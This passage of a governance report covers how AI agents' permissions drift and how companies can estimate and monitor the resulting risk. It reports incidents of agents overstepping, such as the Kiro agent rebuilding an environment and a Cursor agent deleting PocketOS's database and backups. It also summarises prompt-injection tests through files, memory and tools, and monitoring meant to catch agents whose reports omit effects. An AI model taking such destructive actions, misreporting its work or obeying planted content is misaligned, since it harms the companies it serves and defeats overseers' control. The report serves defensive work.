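Finding that kind of change requires the same sort of evidence as writing an effect contract. Zhou and Zhang suggest comparing that evidence between versions and flagging any new disclosure or change to outside records. For a remote service, the company may have only the traffic on its own network, which doesn't include data the supplier forwards from the supplier's servers.

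Keeping a tool at an old version delays security fixes. It also doesn't always prevent changes, because a local connector often passes requests to a remote service that can still change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a list of approved tools and versions that someone regularly verifies as secure.

### Old grants and new uses

Sometimes the permission, credential and tool stay the same, but people start using the agent for something else. For example, a company might let an assistant read a shared drive to prepare for meetings. If a manager later asks it to help with pay reviews, the assistant needs no new access, so nothing prompts anyone to ask whether the original approval covered this work.

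Wang and colleagues use the term "overextension of delegated authority" for cases where permissions or decisions delegated for one purpose gradually extend into broader activities. They found it in 44 of their 695 incidents, or 6.3%. A person was involved in each of the agent's contributions in 16 of the 44, while the agent acted on its own for longer stretches in the other 28.

Overextension appears in 3.5% of the collection's 453 more supervised incidents and 11.6% of its 242 more autonomous ones. Wang and colleagues draw no inference about risk from such differences. Their collection contains failures that people reported publicly, and people are more likely to report a database outage than an assistant that reads too many files. The search also missed some incidents. When they checked a sample of 280 records they had set aside, 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, they missed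 about 230 incidents overall.

The category is also broad enough to include both the cached GitHub repositories and an allegation that Apple's Siri recorded conversations without its wake phrase and passed the data to advertisers. Apple paid $95 million to settle the case without admitting liability.

The outage caused by Amazon's Kiro agent belongs to the same category. The agent was running with an engineer's elevated permissions when it decided to delete and rebuild the environment. Wang and colleagues argue that it inherited the engineer's place in the approval process along with those permissions, so a safeguard meant to involve a second person no longer did.

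In another of their cases, a Cursor coding agent was doing routine work on a test system for the company PocketOS. It used a token that someone had issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed deletion of live data, and in about nine seconds the agent deleted the production database and every backup stored with it. Wang and colleagues class this mainly as a failure to leave time for anyone to intervene, but it also shows how a permission's purpose can be lost, because nothing in the token limited the agent to managing domains.

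### A stronger model with the same permissions

Replacing an agent's model can let the agent do more without changing its permissions. A company might have let an assistant read budgets and offer letters when its model could only summarise them one at a time. A newer model may combine them and work out a colleague's salary. Approving this access was reasonable for the old model, and the approval record would look the same after the switch.

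Small improvements can matter a great deal in long tasks. Suppose a harmful result requires six steps in a row, and the old model completes each step 70% of the time while the new one manages 95%. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all six rises from

0.70⁶ ≈ 12% to 0.95⁶ ≈ 74%.

The company might have treated the result as unlikely based on a test of the old model, but the new model would reach it in most attempts.

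A better model will not necessarily try to overreach, and it could also be more careful. The evidence so far is mixed: GPT-6 Astra overreached less than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own test but more in the UK AI Security Institute's exercises. A company therefore cannot assume that an upgrade will make old permissions either safer or more dangerous.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to evaluate agents under changing conditions, including changes of model. In its closing checklist, OpenAI calls for a new review when a deployment gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new execution environment, but does not list a change of model. A company that followed only the checklist could miss drift caused by a new model, particularly if its supplier updates the model automatically.

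### Predicting where permissions will end up

A reviewer can inspect the permissions an agent has today, but it would be more useful to know which permissions the agent could acquire later under the company's rules for sharing and delegation. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no procedure can answer this question for every possible set of rules.

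An access matrix is a table of the permissions in a system. Each row is a user or program, each column is something it might act on, and each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over that thing. A rule can change the table by checking whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, adding or removing rights, rows or columns. For example, one rule might let an agent that owns a folder give another agent the right to read it. Another might let an agent create a sub-agent and pass on its own rights.

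A right leaks if a rule adds it to a cell that did not contain it before. The question is whether any sequence of permitted changes to a given table could leak a particular right. For example, a company might ask whether an agent that deals with suppliers could ever gain the right to read payroll.

The proof shows that such rules can imitate any computer program. The cells serve as the program's memory, the rules carry out its steps, and new rows and columns add memory when the program needs it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman arranged the rules so that the right leaks exactly when the program stops. A procedure that could always predict a leak could therefore also predict whether any given program will stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

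The answer becomes available if the rules are simpler. If they cannot create new users, programs or objects, the number of possible tables is finite. With three agents, four tools and two rights for each pair, there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 yes-or-no entries and

2²⁴ ≈ 16.8 million

possible tables, which a computer can search. Every further entry doubles the number, so this method soon becomes impractical for larger systems. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also found a procedure for systems in which each rule makes only one change. That excludes a rule which creates a sub-agent and gives it rights in the same step.

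Another option is to fix the rules in advance. In the take-grant model, programs can pass on rights only through a few standard operations, and a computer can check for leaks in time proportional to the size of the system. Without such fixed rules, no algorithm can check every system for leaks, even if rights can never be removed.

Agent platforms often let agents create sub-agents and hand them work, which makes it hard to predict how permissions will change. The six cyber agencies recommend barring agents from changing their own privileges. They also recommend barring agents from delegating without approval unless the delegation has an expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants. If only a person can add rights, an automatic leak is impossible, but the company then has to predict what its staff will approve, which the theorem doesn't cover.

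The result shows that no single procedure works for every set of rules, but many particular deployments are simple enough to analyse. It also concerns only which rights an agent can obtain, not what the agent does with them. The Cursor agent already held the right to delete PocketOS's database, so it did not need to obtain any further rights to do so.

### What revocation can and cannot undo

Short-lived credentials reduce the need to predict, because access ends unless it is renewed. OpenAI recommends giving each task its own token, which the agent's software exchanges for narrower, short-lived credentials that each work for one service. In Kolhe's example, a one-hour credential that the system renews only while the task is open would expire on day 10, so the agent could not read anything on day 45.

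Renewal has to depend on whether the task is still in progress. If a program renews the credential every hour without checking this, the credential is in effect permanent, even though its value keeps changing. For rare and serious actions, the six agencies recommend issuing a credential only when the agent needs it.

Sometimes a company can't wait for a credential to expire and has to revoke it. According to Zhou and Zhang, the effect of revoking it depends on how far the operation has gone.

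| When the company revokes access | What revocation stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent makes a request | The request | Nothing from that request |
| After the agent has read the data | Further reads | Copies in its context, memory or drafts |
| After a service has accepted a request | New requests | The pending action, unless the service cancels it |
| After a request has timed out | A retry | Uncertainty about whether the action happened |
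| After data has reached an outsider | Further disclosures | The outsider's copy |

Suppose the assistant schedules a payment to the printing firm for nine o'clock tomorrow. The payment service checks the assistant's credential and accepts the instruction. The manager then discovers a mistake and revokes the assistant's access. The payment still goes out in the morning, because the service checked the credential only when it accepted the instruction. To stop the payment, she also has to cancel it directly, if the service allows that.

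A better design would check the authorization again just before the money moves. Zhou and Zhang propose recording which version of a grant authorized each operation, so that a later check can detect whether the grant has been withdrawn. This applies complete mediation to the payment itself as well as to the request. The payment service must cooperate, and services differ in whether they can cancel a request, recognise a duplicate or report what happened.

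OpenAI notes that stopping an agent in an emergency may leave valid tokens with other services, and that revoking its credential does not stop work already under way. A company has to do both, then look for any tasks the agent has passed on. Delegation complicates this because several people may have authorized the same agent. VERA, a system described in Zhou and Zhang's survey, revokes one delegation but lets a shared agent keep its access as long as another independent approval supports it. This is convenient when two departments use the agent, but a manager who withdraws her approval could wrongly believe she has shut it off.

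None of these designs can recover data that has already been taken. When Salesloft cut the connections on 20 August, the known thefts from Salesforce had been going on since 8 August. The revocation disabled the tokens, but the intruders kept the data they had taken.

Researchers seem to have paid less attention to ending access than to extending what agents retain. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on persistent agents and found that more of them deal with accumulating and retrieving stored information than with governing, recovering or giving it up. They describe the collection as a map of the field rather than a complete count, so it shows this tendency only roughly.

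### Poor identity management or a new problem

Much of this is familiar from managing computer accounts. Former employees keep access, shared passwords last for years, and phone apps ask for new permissions after an update. The six cyber agencies want organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. Anthropic argues that agents create a new category of harm, but it also says that the agent tool ecosystem lags behind standard practice elsewhere in basic care over credentials and permissions. On this view, companies mostly need to do for agents what they should already do for other software.

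The Salesloft Drift token theft supports that view. The product was an AI agent, but the thieves could have done the same with tokens for an ordinary calendar plug-in. Tokens with narrower permissions and more secure token storage would have helped in either case.

Kolhe argues that agents pose a new problem because identity systems assume people who log in, finish a task and log out. This is the weaker form of the argument, because companies have run backup programs, payroll jobs and other unattended software for decades, and those don't log out either.

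A year of disuse is weaker evidence that a permission is harmless when an AI agent holds it than when a conventional program does. A payroll program that has not used a permission for a year will probably not use it tomorrow, because someone would first have to change its code or an attacker would have to take it over. An agent may use the same permission after one unusual request or error message. Past use is also weaker evidence that an agent needs a permission, since the agent may have used it for something nobody wanted.

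A company can also upgrade an agent's abilities without changing its access. When conventional software gains features, its developers can usually list them, and a reviewer can compare the list with the existing permissions. But a supplier cannot list every new way a stronger model might combine a budget, an offer letter and an email account.

Four of the six causes of standing drift therefore look like ordinary identity management problems: accumulated permissions, stored decisions, lingering credentials and changed tools. Agents make them more urgent, but expiry dates, fresh checks and version control address them much as they do for other software. The other two, new uses and new models, are harder because access records can be accurate and still not show the change. For those, a company has to examine the agent's work and test the new model with the agent's existing permissions.

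## How teams can estimate and track the remaining risk

Before a company examines an agent's work or tests a new model with old permissions, it has to decide what to look for and how to record it. Guidance from OpenAI and from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners covers inventories, reviews and monitoring. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) explains how to build a risk register, which lists an organisation's known risks and how it handles them. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tests whether a reply reporting success matches what the call did.

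A team could combine this work in six steps.

1. List every effect the agent can produce, and note which ones need no further decision. The fields come mostly from OpenAI.
2. Write a register of the ways in which permitted actions could still cause harm. Khoo and colleagues supply the basic method, while the fields for evidence, acceptance and expiry are a synthesis.
3. Review a random sample of tasks and calculate how common harmful actions could be. The statistics are standard, and applying them here is a synthesis.
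4. Watch a few measures between reviews. The six agencies recommend monitoring, but the choice of measures is a synthesis.
5. Repeat the review after certain changes, and test combinations of tools. OpenAI recommends both, and the synthesis adds some triggers.
6. Log permission, attempted action and confirmed effect separately, as OpenAI and Waghmare and Sufi suggest.

Logging is the last step because the earlier steps determine what to record, but it has to be running before anyone can review a sample. Nobody has tested the six steps together.

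### An inventory of effects

OpenAI advises companies to keep an inventory of all their agents, including pilots. The inventory records each agent's accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can access, and the actions it can take. A second inventory lists approved capabilities and the expected effect of each. The effects are the most important part to get right, because a list of tools alone would not reveal the calendar leak.

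Suppose the company has already added the daily payment cap, the approval for outside emails and the network limits.

| Effect | Owner | Purpose | Data or money within reach | Destinations | What completes without another decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file | IT manager | Prepare briefings | The whole shared drive, including salaries | The company that hosts the model | Every read |
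| Send an email | Office manager | Answer routine mail | Anything the assistant has read | Any address | Messages to colleagues |
| Create a calendar entry | Office manager | Arrange meetings | Anything the assistant has read | Any guest, inside or outside the company | Every entry, with its description |
| Pay a supplier | Finance manager | Settle routine bills | The company's bank account | Suppliers on the approved list | Payments of up to $2,000 a day in total |

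The last column shows where to look first. Calendar invitations are still an open route to outsiders.

The team should check what each tool does, because the supplier's description may omit an effect. For example, the team can create a calendar entry from a test account, invite an outside address it controls, and look at what arrives.

Khoo and colleagues recommend listing capabilities, such as making business transactions or sending official communications, rather than individual tools, because tools are too numerous and change too fast. Several search services do the same job, while a single GitHub connector can do many different ones. Listing capabilities saves work for a company with dozens of agents. But two tools with the same capability can differ in important ways. For example, one mail service might hold messages for ten minutes while another sends them at once. Capabilities are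 therefore a good starting point for the inventory, and the company can add each tool's effects afterwards.

An inventory also misses agents that nobody registered. The six agencies recommend comparing the register with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key not on the register. If the inventory lists 12 agents and the company's identity system shows 15 active agent accounts, someone needs to find out what the other three are. One may belong to a pilot that ended months ago. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, counts such orphaned identities among the main risks of agents.

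### A register for the office assistant

The register describes how the assistant's actions, listed in the inventory, could go wrong even when every check works. The three entries below are invented, but they are based on cases from the running example.

| | Unmodelled action | Tool chain | Standing drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The assistant puts rival quotes in a calendar invitation to a supplier | It reads the salary file for a budget report, then attaches the file to an email to the whole team | The payment tool, added for one quarter-end, stays active, and the assistant pays a wrong invoice every working day |
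| Control that lets it through | Permission to edit the calendar | Separate permissions to read the drive and to email colleagues | The approved-supplier list and the $2,000 daily cap |
| Worst completed effect | A supplier learns every rival price | The whole team learns everyone's pay | $42,000 over 21 working days, until the monthly review of accounts |
| Reversibility | None once the supplier has read it | The company can delete the email, but people will remember it | Refunds, if the supplier agrees |
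| Evidence | The team reproduced it with a test account | Each step worked alone, and nobody has tried them together | The tool is still active but has made no payment since the quarter ended |
| Owner | Office manager | HR manager | Finance manager |
| Risk accepted by | Managing director | Managing director, until the salary file moves | Finance director |
| Acceptance expires | 31 March 2027 | 31 December 2026 | 31 January 2027 |

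The owner keeps the entry up to date and works on reducing the risk. A different person accepts the risk, because an owner such as an office manager who relies on the assistant every day has an incentive to think it is small. The person who accepts the risk also needs the authority to bear the loss. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to define risk ownership in their policies and to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

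The evidence field separates what the team has seen from what it suspects. Without it, the salary email and the calendar invitation would look equally well established, although the team has reproduced only one of them.

An expiry date has no effect unless the company decides in advance what happens when it passes. By default, the company could switch off the payment tool. Switching off the calendar would stop the assistant from booking meetings, so a better default there would be to require approval for every invitation to an outsider.

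The register has no field for likelihood because the team doesn't yet have data to estimate it, and a guess would tend to stay in the register after people forgot it was a guess.

### The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework

Khoo and Foo of GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, developed a framework with Lee that builds its register in a different order, starting from a general list of risks for all agents. Each risk has a source, a failure mode and a resulting hazard. The source may be a component such as the model or its memory, a design choice such as access control, or a capability such as running code. In the failure mode, the agent errs, someone manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions.

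A team selects the risks that apply to its agent and scores each from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood. Risks that reach the organisation's thresholds on both scales need controls. Khoo and colleagues list 38 applicable risks for a hypothetical research agent. Ten of these reach the thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and they need 17 controls. A hypothetical coding agent has 48 applicable risks, and 25 reach the thresholds because its company sets a lower likelihood threshold of 3.

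This gives developers a short list of things to do, and low-risk agents get lighter treatment. But under the double threshold, both example companies would drop a rare catastrophe that scored 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood. A team could avoid this by keeping every risk with the highest impact score, however unlikely.

Khoo and colleagues also suggest limiting the register to risks backed by research or industry cases. That keeps out speculation, but an unmodelled action usually has no such backing before it first happens. The calendar leak, for example, might not have qualified until a similar leak had happened at another company.

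The framework asks teams to assess residual risk after applying the controls. Khoo and colleagues call this assessment intrinsically difficult and name interactions between capabilities as a common source of residual risk. However, their draft register lists each risk under a single component, design choice or capability, so a chain such as the salary email has no obvious place. They also acknowledge that they have not evaluated the framework empirically. The framework seems most useful for choosing controls at the start, while the office assistant's register tracks what can still happen once those controls are in place.

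### What a clean sample can show

Imagine a larger company whose assistants complete 50,000 tasks a month. Reviewers examine 3,000 tasks, chosen at random and independent of one another, and find no harmful action. If the true rate of harmful tasks is p, the chance of a completely clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.1%.

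If reviewers find no harmful tasks in a random sample, they can divide three by the number of tasks sampled to get an approximate 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful tasks. A clean sample of 3,000 gives a bound of 0.1%, or about 50 harmful tasks a month if the agents run 50,000. The true number may be far lower, even zero. To bring the bound down to five a month, reviewers would need a clean sample of 30,000.

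This assumes that reviewers notice every harmful action. If they detect 80% of cases, the bound becomes

3 ÷ (3,000 × 0.8) = 0.125%,

or about 62 a month. One harmful task in the sample would raise the figure to about 79 with perfect detection and 99 with 80% detection.

To measure detection, the company can mix known bad cases into the reviewers' work. If it plants 50 and they find 40, the estimated detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 68%, which would put the bound at about 73 a month. The planted cases only cover actions that somebody thought of. Reviewers may do much worse on unmodelled actions, such as sending a calendar invitation with too much detail, because these don't look like incidents.

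Independence matters as much as sample size. Suppose the 3,000 tasks are 300 requests, each repeated ten times. In the benchmark by Cao and colleagues, a model that drifted on a task once usually did so again, so the repeats would add little information. If every repeat gave the same result, the effective sample size would be 300 and the bound would be 1%, or 500 a month.

The count of clean tasks has to restart whenever a change could alter the failure rate, such as a change to the model, the tools, the permissions, the agent's instructions or the mix of tasks. Three thousand clean tasks with last month's model are only weak evidence about this month's. A company that changes models every month can never have more than a month of evidence, unless it assumes the new model is no worse.

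Restarting the sample can also hide bad results. If the true rate of harmful tasks is 0.05%, a sample of 3,000 tasks will be clean about 22% of the time. A team that makes a small fix and restarts after every harmful task will eventually get a clean sample, even if none of the fixes worked. The team should keep the earlier results and report how many times it restarted.

Reviewers can also count incidents too early. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga lists delays in incidents that AI developers disclosed in 2026. An Anthropic model's false tip to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, and Google took roughly four months to confirm one involving Gemini. These incidents happened during training or evaluation, so they don't show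 how long discovery takes in an office. But they suggest that harm from a month that seemed free of it may be discovered a few months later.

### Attackers and rare severe losses

A random sample of ordinary work is little help in estimating the risk from attackers, because they look for requests that the agent handles wrongly. An agent could process 3,000 real invoices correctly and still follow malicious instructions in the first invoice that contains them. The company needs separate attack tests, but it can't convert their results into a monthly rate because nobody knows how often attackers will try or how quickly they will learn.

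Attack tests also have to cover several routes by which harmful content can reach an agent. In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) put harmful content into 328 office-style cases and ran each with 20 combinations of model and agent software. The content arrived through a user's message, a file, a web page, an add-on skill, stored memory or a tool. The same strategy often had quite different results depending on the route, so an agent that ignores a malicious web page may still be misled by the same strategy when the content is in its memory.

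Of the 6,560 runs, 4,461 (68.0%) showed at least one of the signs of unsafe behaviour that the researchers had specified in advance. In 4,344 (97%) of those unsafe runs, the agent also completed the user's task, so a reviewer who judged only the finished work would have accepted them. Every case contained planted content, so the 68% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

Sampling is also likely to miss rare, severe losses. Suppose one task in 100,000 ends in the deletion of a customer database. A sample of 3,000 tasks has about a 3% chance of including such a deletion, but a company running 50,000 tasks a month should expect one every two months. No realistic amount of review would give much warning. For losses of this size, the maximum completed effect is a better guide than the sampled rate.

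### Six measures to watch

Sampling takes time, so a team also needs figures it can check every week.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope calls per task | Calls outside the task scope, divided by tasks reviewed | The figure changes if reviewers redraw the boundary |
| First-time tool sequences | Sequences of tools that this agent has not used before, per 1,000 tasks | Most new sequences are harmless, and a familiar one can still leak data |
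| Idle permissions | Share of permissions the agent has not used for 90 days | One unwanted use makes a permission look necessary |
| Age of grants | Time since someone last compared a grant with its current purpose | Approving everything without reading resets the age to zero |
| Approval refusals | Share of approval requests that people refuse | A low figure may mean safe requests or inattentive approvers |
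| Time to revoke | Time from the decision to stop an agent until its last action under the old authority | Disabling the credential may not end the work |

The average number of out-of-scope calls per task doesn't show how those calls are distributed. If reviewers find 60 in 1,000 tasks, the average is 0.06 whether 60 tasks had one each or a single task had all 60. The drift rate, which is the share of tasks with at least one out-of-scope call, would be 6% in the first case and 0.1% in the second. The two cases need different responses, because the first suggests a recurring problem and the second a failure in a single run.

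For tracking tool sequences that an assistant hasn't used before, pairs of individual tools are probably a reasonable place to start. If the team groups tools under four tags, a busy assistant might use every pair of tags in its first week, and the measure would then stay at zero whatever the assistant did. There are thousands of possible sequences of three individual tools, so new ones would keep turning up and most would mean nothing.

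The refusal rate is the hardest figure to interpret. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 requests, ten of which should be refused. An attentive manager who catches eight has a refusal rate of 0.8%. If the rate later falls to 0.2%, the assistant may be making only two bad requests, both of which the manager caught, or the manager may be catching only two of ten. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads identity work in NIST's cybersecurity division, has warned of "consent exhaustion", in which people face too many requests. Planting an occasional request that should be refused would show which explanation is right.

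Time to revoke depends on which event the team counts as the end. In a drill, a manager might order the assistant to stop at 9:00 a.m. IT disables its credential at 9:02, a token it had already obtained expires at 10:00, and a payment it had scheduled goes out at 9:00 the next morning. The time to revoke is two minutes, one hour or 24 hours, depending on the event chosen, and only the last figure covers everything the assistant did. OpenAI recommends holding drills before giving agents broad autonomy, including one with a compromised tool and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

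### What the agencies advise teams to monitor

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to log every change to an agent's identity and privileges, and to audit these logs regularly for drift. The audits would reveal permissions that nobody has removed. For in-task drift, they recommend comparing the agent's current objectives with an approved baseline before it acts, and flagging differences between its stated plan and its actions. If the office assistant's plan mentions only the calendar but the file service shows that it opened the salary file, someone should investigate the discrepancy.

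They also recommend alerts for unusual behaviour. As with RATION's thresholds, the team should check past runs for overreach before using them as the baseline.

The agencies want several independent systems, rather than a single monitor, to check the agent's reports against system logs, and they want agents to have no write access to those logs. A request to delete a log should wait until a person approves it. That approval requirement would have stopped the update agent in their earlier scenario from deleting the firewall records.

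The agencies acknowledge that agents can act faster than people can follow, that tools may do things outside the area the company monitors, and that the logs are long and repetitive. A company that records everything may therefore find little useful information in its logs. Starting with the effects in the inventory that need no further decision would keep the work manageable.

### Changes that call for another review

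The table extends OpenAI's triggers for a new review with a change of model, new kinds of work and some events unrelated to access.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The agent gains a tool, or a tool gains an action | The inventory entry and the combination tests that involve the tool |
| The agent can reach new data or a new destination | The worst completed effect in every related register entry |
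| The company or its supplier changes the model | The combination tests, the attack tests and the sampled count |
| People give the agent a new kind of work | The purpose and task scope, with a separate count for the new work |
| Someone raises a limit or removes an approval | The worst completed effect, followed by a new acceptance of the risk |
| An incident or near miss occurs | The matching entry, and entries for tools with similar effects |
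| An acceptance of risk expires | The evidence, then the decision to accept the risk |

Kantara uses the term "identity drift" for the third and fourth kinds of change, in which an agent's capabilities evolve while its levels of trust and authorization stay the same. The team needs to be told about such changes, but a supplier that updates a model automatically may not do so, which is a reason to record the exact model version in every log entry and raise an alert when the version changes.

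The right-hand column limits each review to what the change could affect, because requiring a full review after every small change would soon lead people to hide changes. Reviewing a new lunch-ordering tool might take an hour, and reviewing a new model might take a week. After an incident, the team has to decide when the agent may start again. The October 2026 practices from NIST and its partner agencies, as summarised by ExecutiveGov, include confirming containment before agents resume work.

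### Testing combinations of tools

OpenAI wants companies to treat tests of tool combinations as seriously as other security tests. Its two examples are an agent that can both access sensitive data and send messages outside the company, and an agent that has both a command line and unrestricted network access.

- Read the salary file, then invite an outsider to a meeting.
- Read a supplier's email, then make a payment that the email asks for.
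- Make ten small payments to one supplier in a day.
- Save a salary in memory on Monday, then email it to a colleague on Tuesday.
- Compress a document, delete the original, then clear out old archives.
- Have two agents draw on the same budget at the same moment.

Teams should test separately whether a control blocks a combination of tool calls and how often the agent would attempt that combination on its own. To test the control, a tester can send the calls directly from a script, without waiting for the agent to attempt them. One run may be enough if the control follows fixed rules. To estimate the attempt rate, the team has to run the agent many times. Even if it makes no attempt in 20 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate is about 14%.

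Testers should check for harm where it would occur. For example, a tester can put an invented salary of $123,457 in a copy of a salary file, run the agent, and then search an outside guest's mailbox for that number. This can reveal a leak that the agent's own report leaves out, but it would miss a salary that the agent had rounded or written in words.

Every test also needs a harmless version, to show how much legitimate work a control blocks. If the company blocks all invitations sent after the assistant reads private data, the first test will pass, but the assistant will no longer be able to read an agenda and invite a supplier to discuss it.

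### Permission, attempt and effect

Many logs show only that the system allowed a call and that the call succeeded. Waghmare and Sufi argue that there are three separate questions: whether the action was permitted, whether an effect occurred, and whether the caller has acceptable evidence of the effect.

The test sent scripted requests to simulated suppliers. In 60 runs, it stopped the program that handles requests at one of three moments: before the supplier acted, after it acted but before it replied, or after the reply arrived but before the program passed it on. A new copy of the program then tried to finish the job, with a different supplier as its first choice. A separate ledger recorded what the suppliers had done.

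In a test by Waghmare and Sufi, all 60 runs ended with a report of success, but in 25 of them the action had happened twice. In 20 of the 25, the program had kept its record of earlier requests only in memory and lost it when it stopped. In the other five, it went back to the original supplier, which did not recognise the repeated request. There were no duplicates when the program kept a lasting record and the supplier detected repeats. The test shows that duplicate payments can occur even when the log records every run as a success. However, 25 out of 60 is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice, because Waghmare and Sufi chose which failures to test and used no language model.

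For the office assistant, a better log might contain entries like these.

| Proposed action | Permission | Attempt | Confirmed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the printing firm $900 | Allowed | Sent once | The bank shows one payment |
| Pay the same invoice after a timeout | Allowed | Sent twice | The bank shows two payments |
| Pay a courier $200 | Allowed | Sent once, no reply | Unknown until the bank confirms |
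| Email the salary file to a supplier | Refused | Stopped before sending | The mail server shows no message |
| Invite the printing firm to a meeting | Allowed | Sent once | The guest's copy contains rival quotes |

The last column has to come from the service that carried out the action, since an agent may leave things out of its own report. TechRadar's contributor recommends treating that report as a claim and keeping the receiving system's log inaccessible to the agent. He also criticises the October practices because they list the model, its surrounding software, the host computer and the network as layers to monitor, but omit the identity records, OAuth grants and API tokens that a deployed agent uses for most of its work. His company sells security services, but his criticism applies to the office assistant, whose emails and payments pass through other companies' systems.

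The log should allow "unknown" as an entry. If every timeout has to be logged as a failure, the assistant or a colleague may pay the courier again.

Blocked attempts are worth counting separately. If an agent has tried to email salary data 40 times and been blocked each time, it has caused no leak, but the company is relying heavily on one control. If someone loosens that control, the agent will probably succeed in sending the data.

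OpenAI's minimum record also includes the person or system that started the task, the agent's identity, the policy that applied, any approvals and the destination. OpenAI warns against collecting content without limit. A log that stores every file the assistant opens would contain another copy of the salaries, probably with different access rules. A reference to the file and its label is usually enough. A company that deletes its records after 30 days would have had none left to examine in any of the three delayed cases that TechRadar describes.

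### NIST's unfinished guidance on agent controls

Companies that prefer to follow an official list of controls for agents will have to wait. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that in September the project outlined a demonstration for teams that build and run software.

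NIST followed with ten principles on 27 October, which *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) presents as part of a series on agent identity and authorization. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, human intervention when the stakes rise, and a record that the agent can't alter. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, much as the log above does. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans to end the project with a practice guide.

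A second NIST project is developing control overlays for AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of security controls tailored from a standard baseline. The project's list includes overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. In early December 2026, however, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still described both as proposed, and the only outline available for download covered predictive AI, which does not include agents.

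The overlays will focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. They could help protect the salary file but may do less about the subscription renewal, which discloses nothing and damages no data, so a company would probably still need its own register entry for commitments an agent can make on its behalf.
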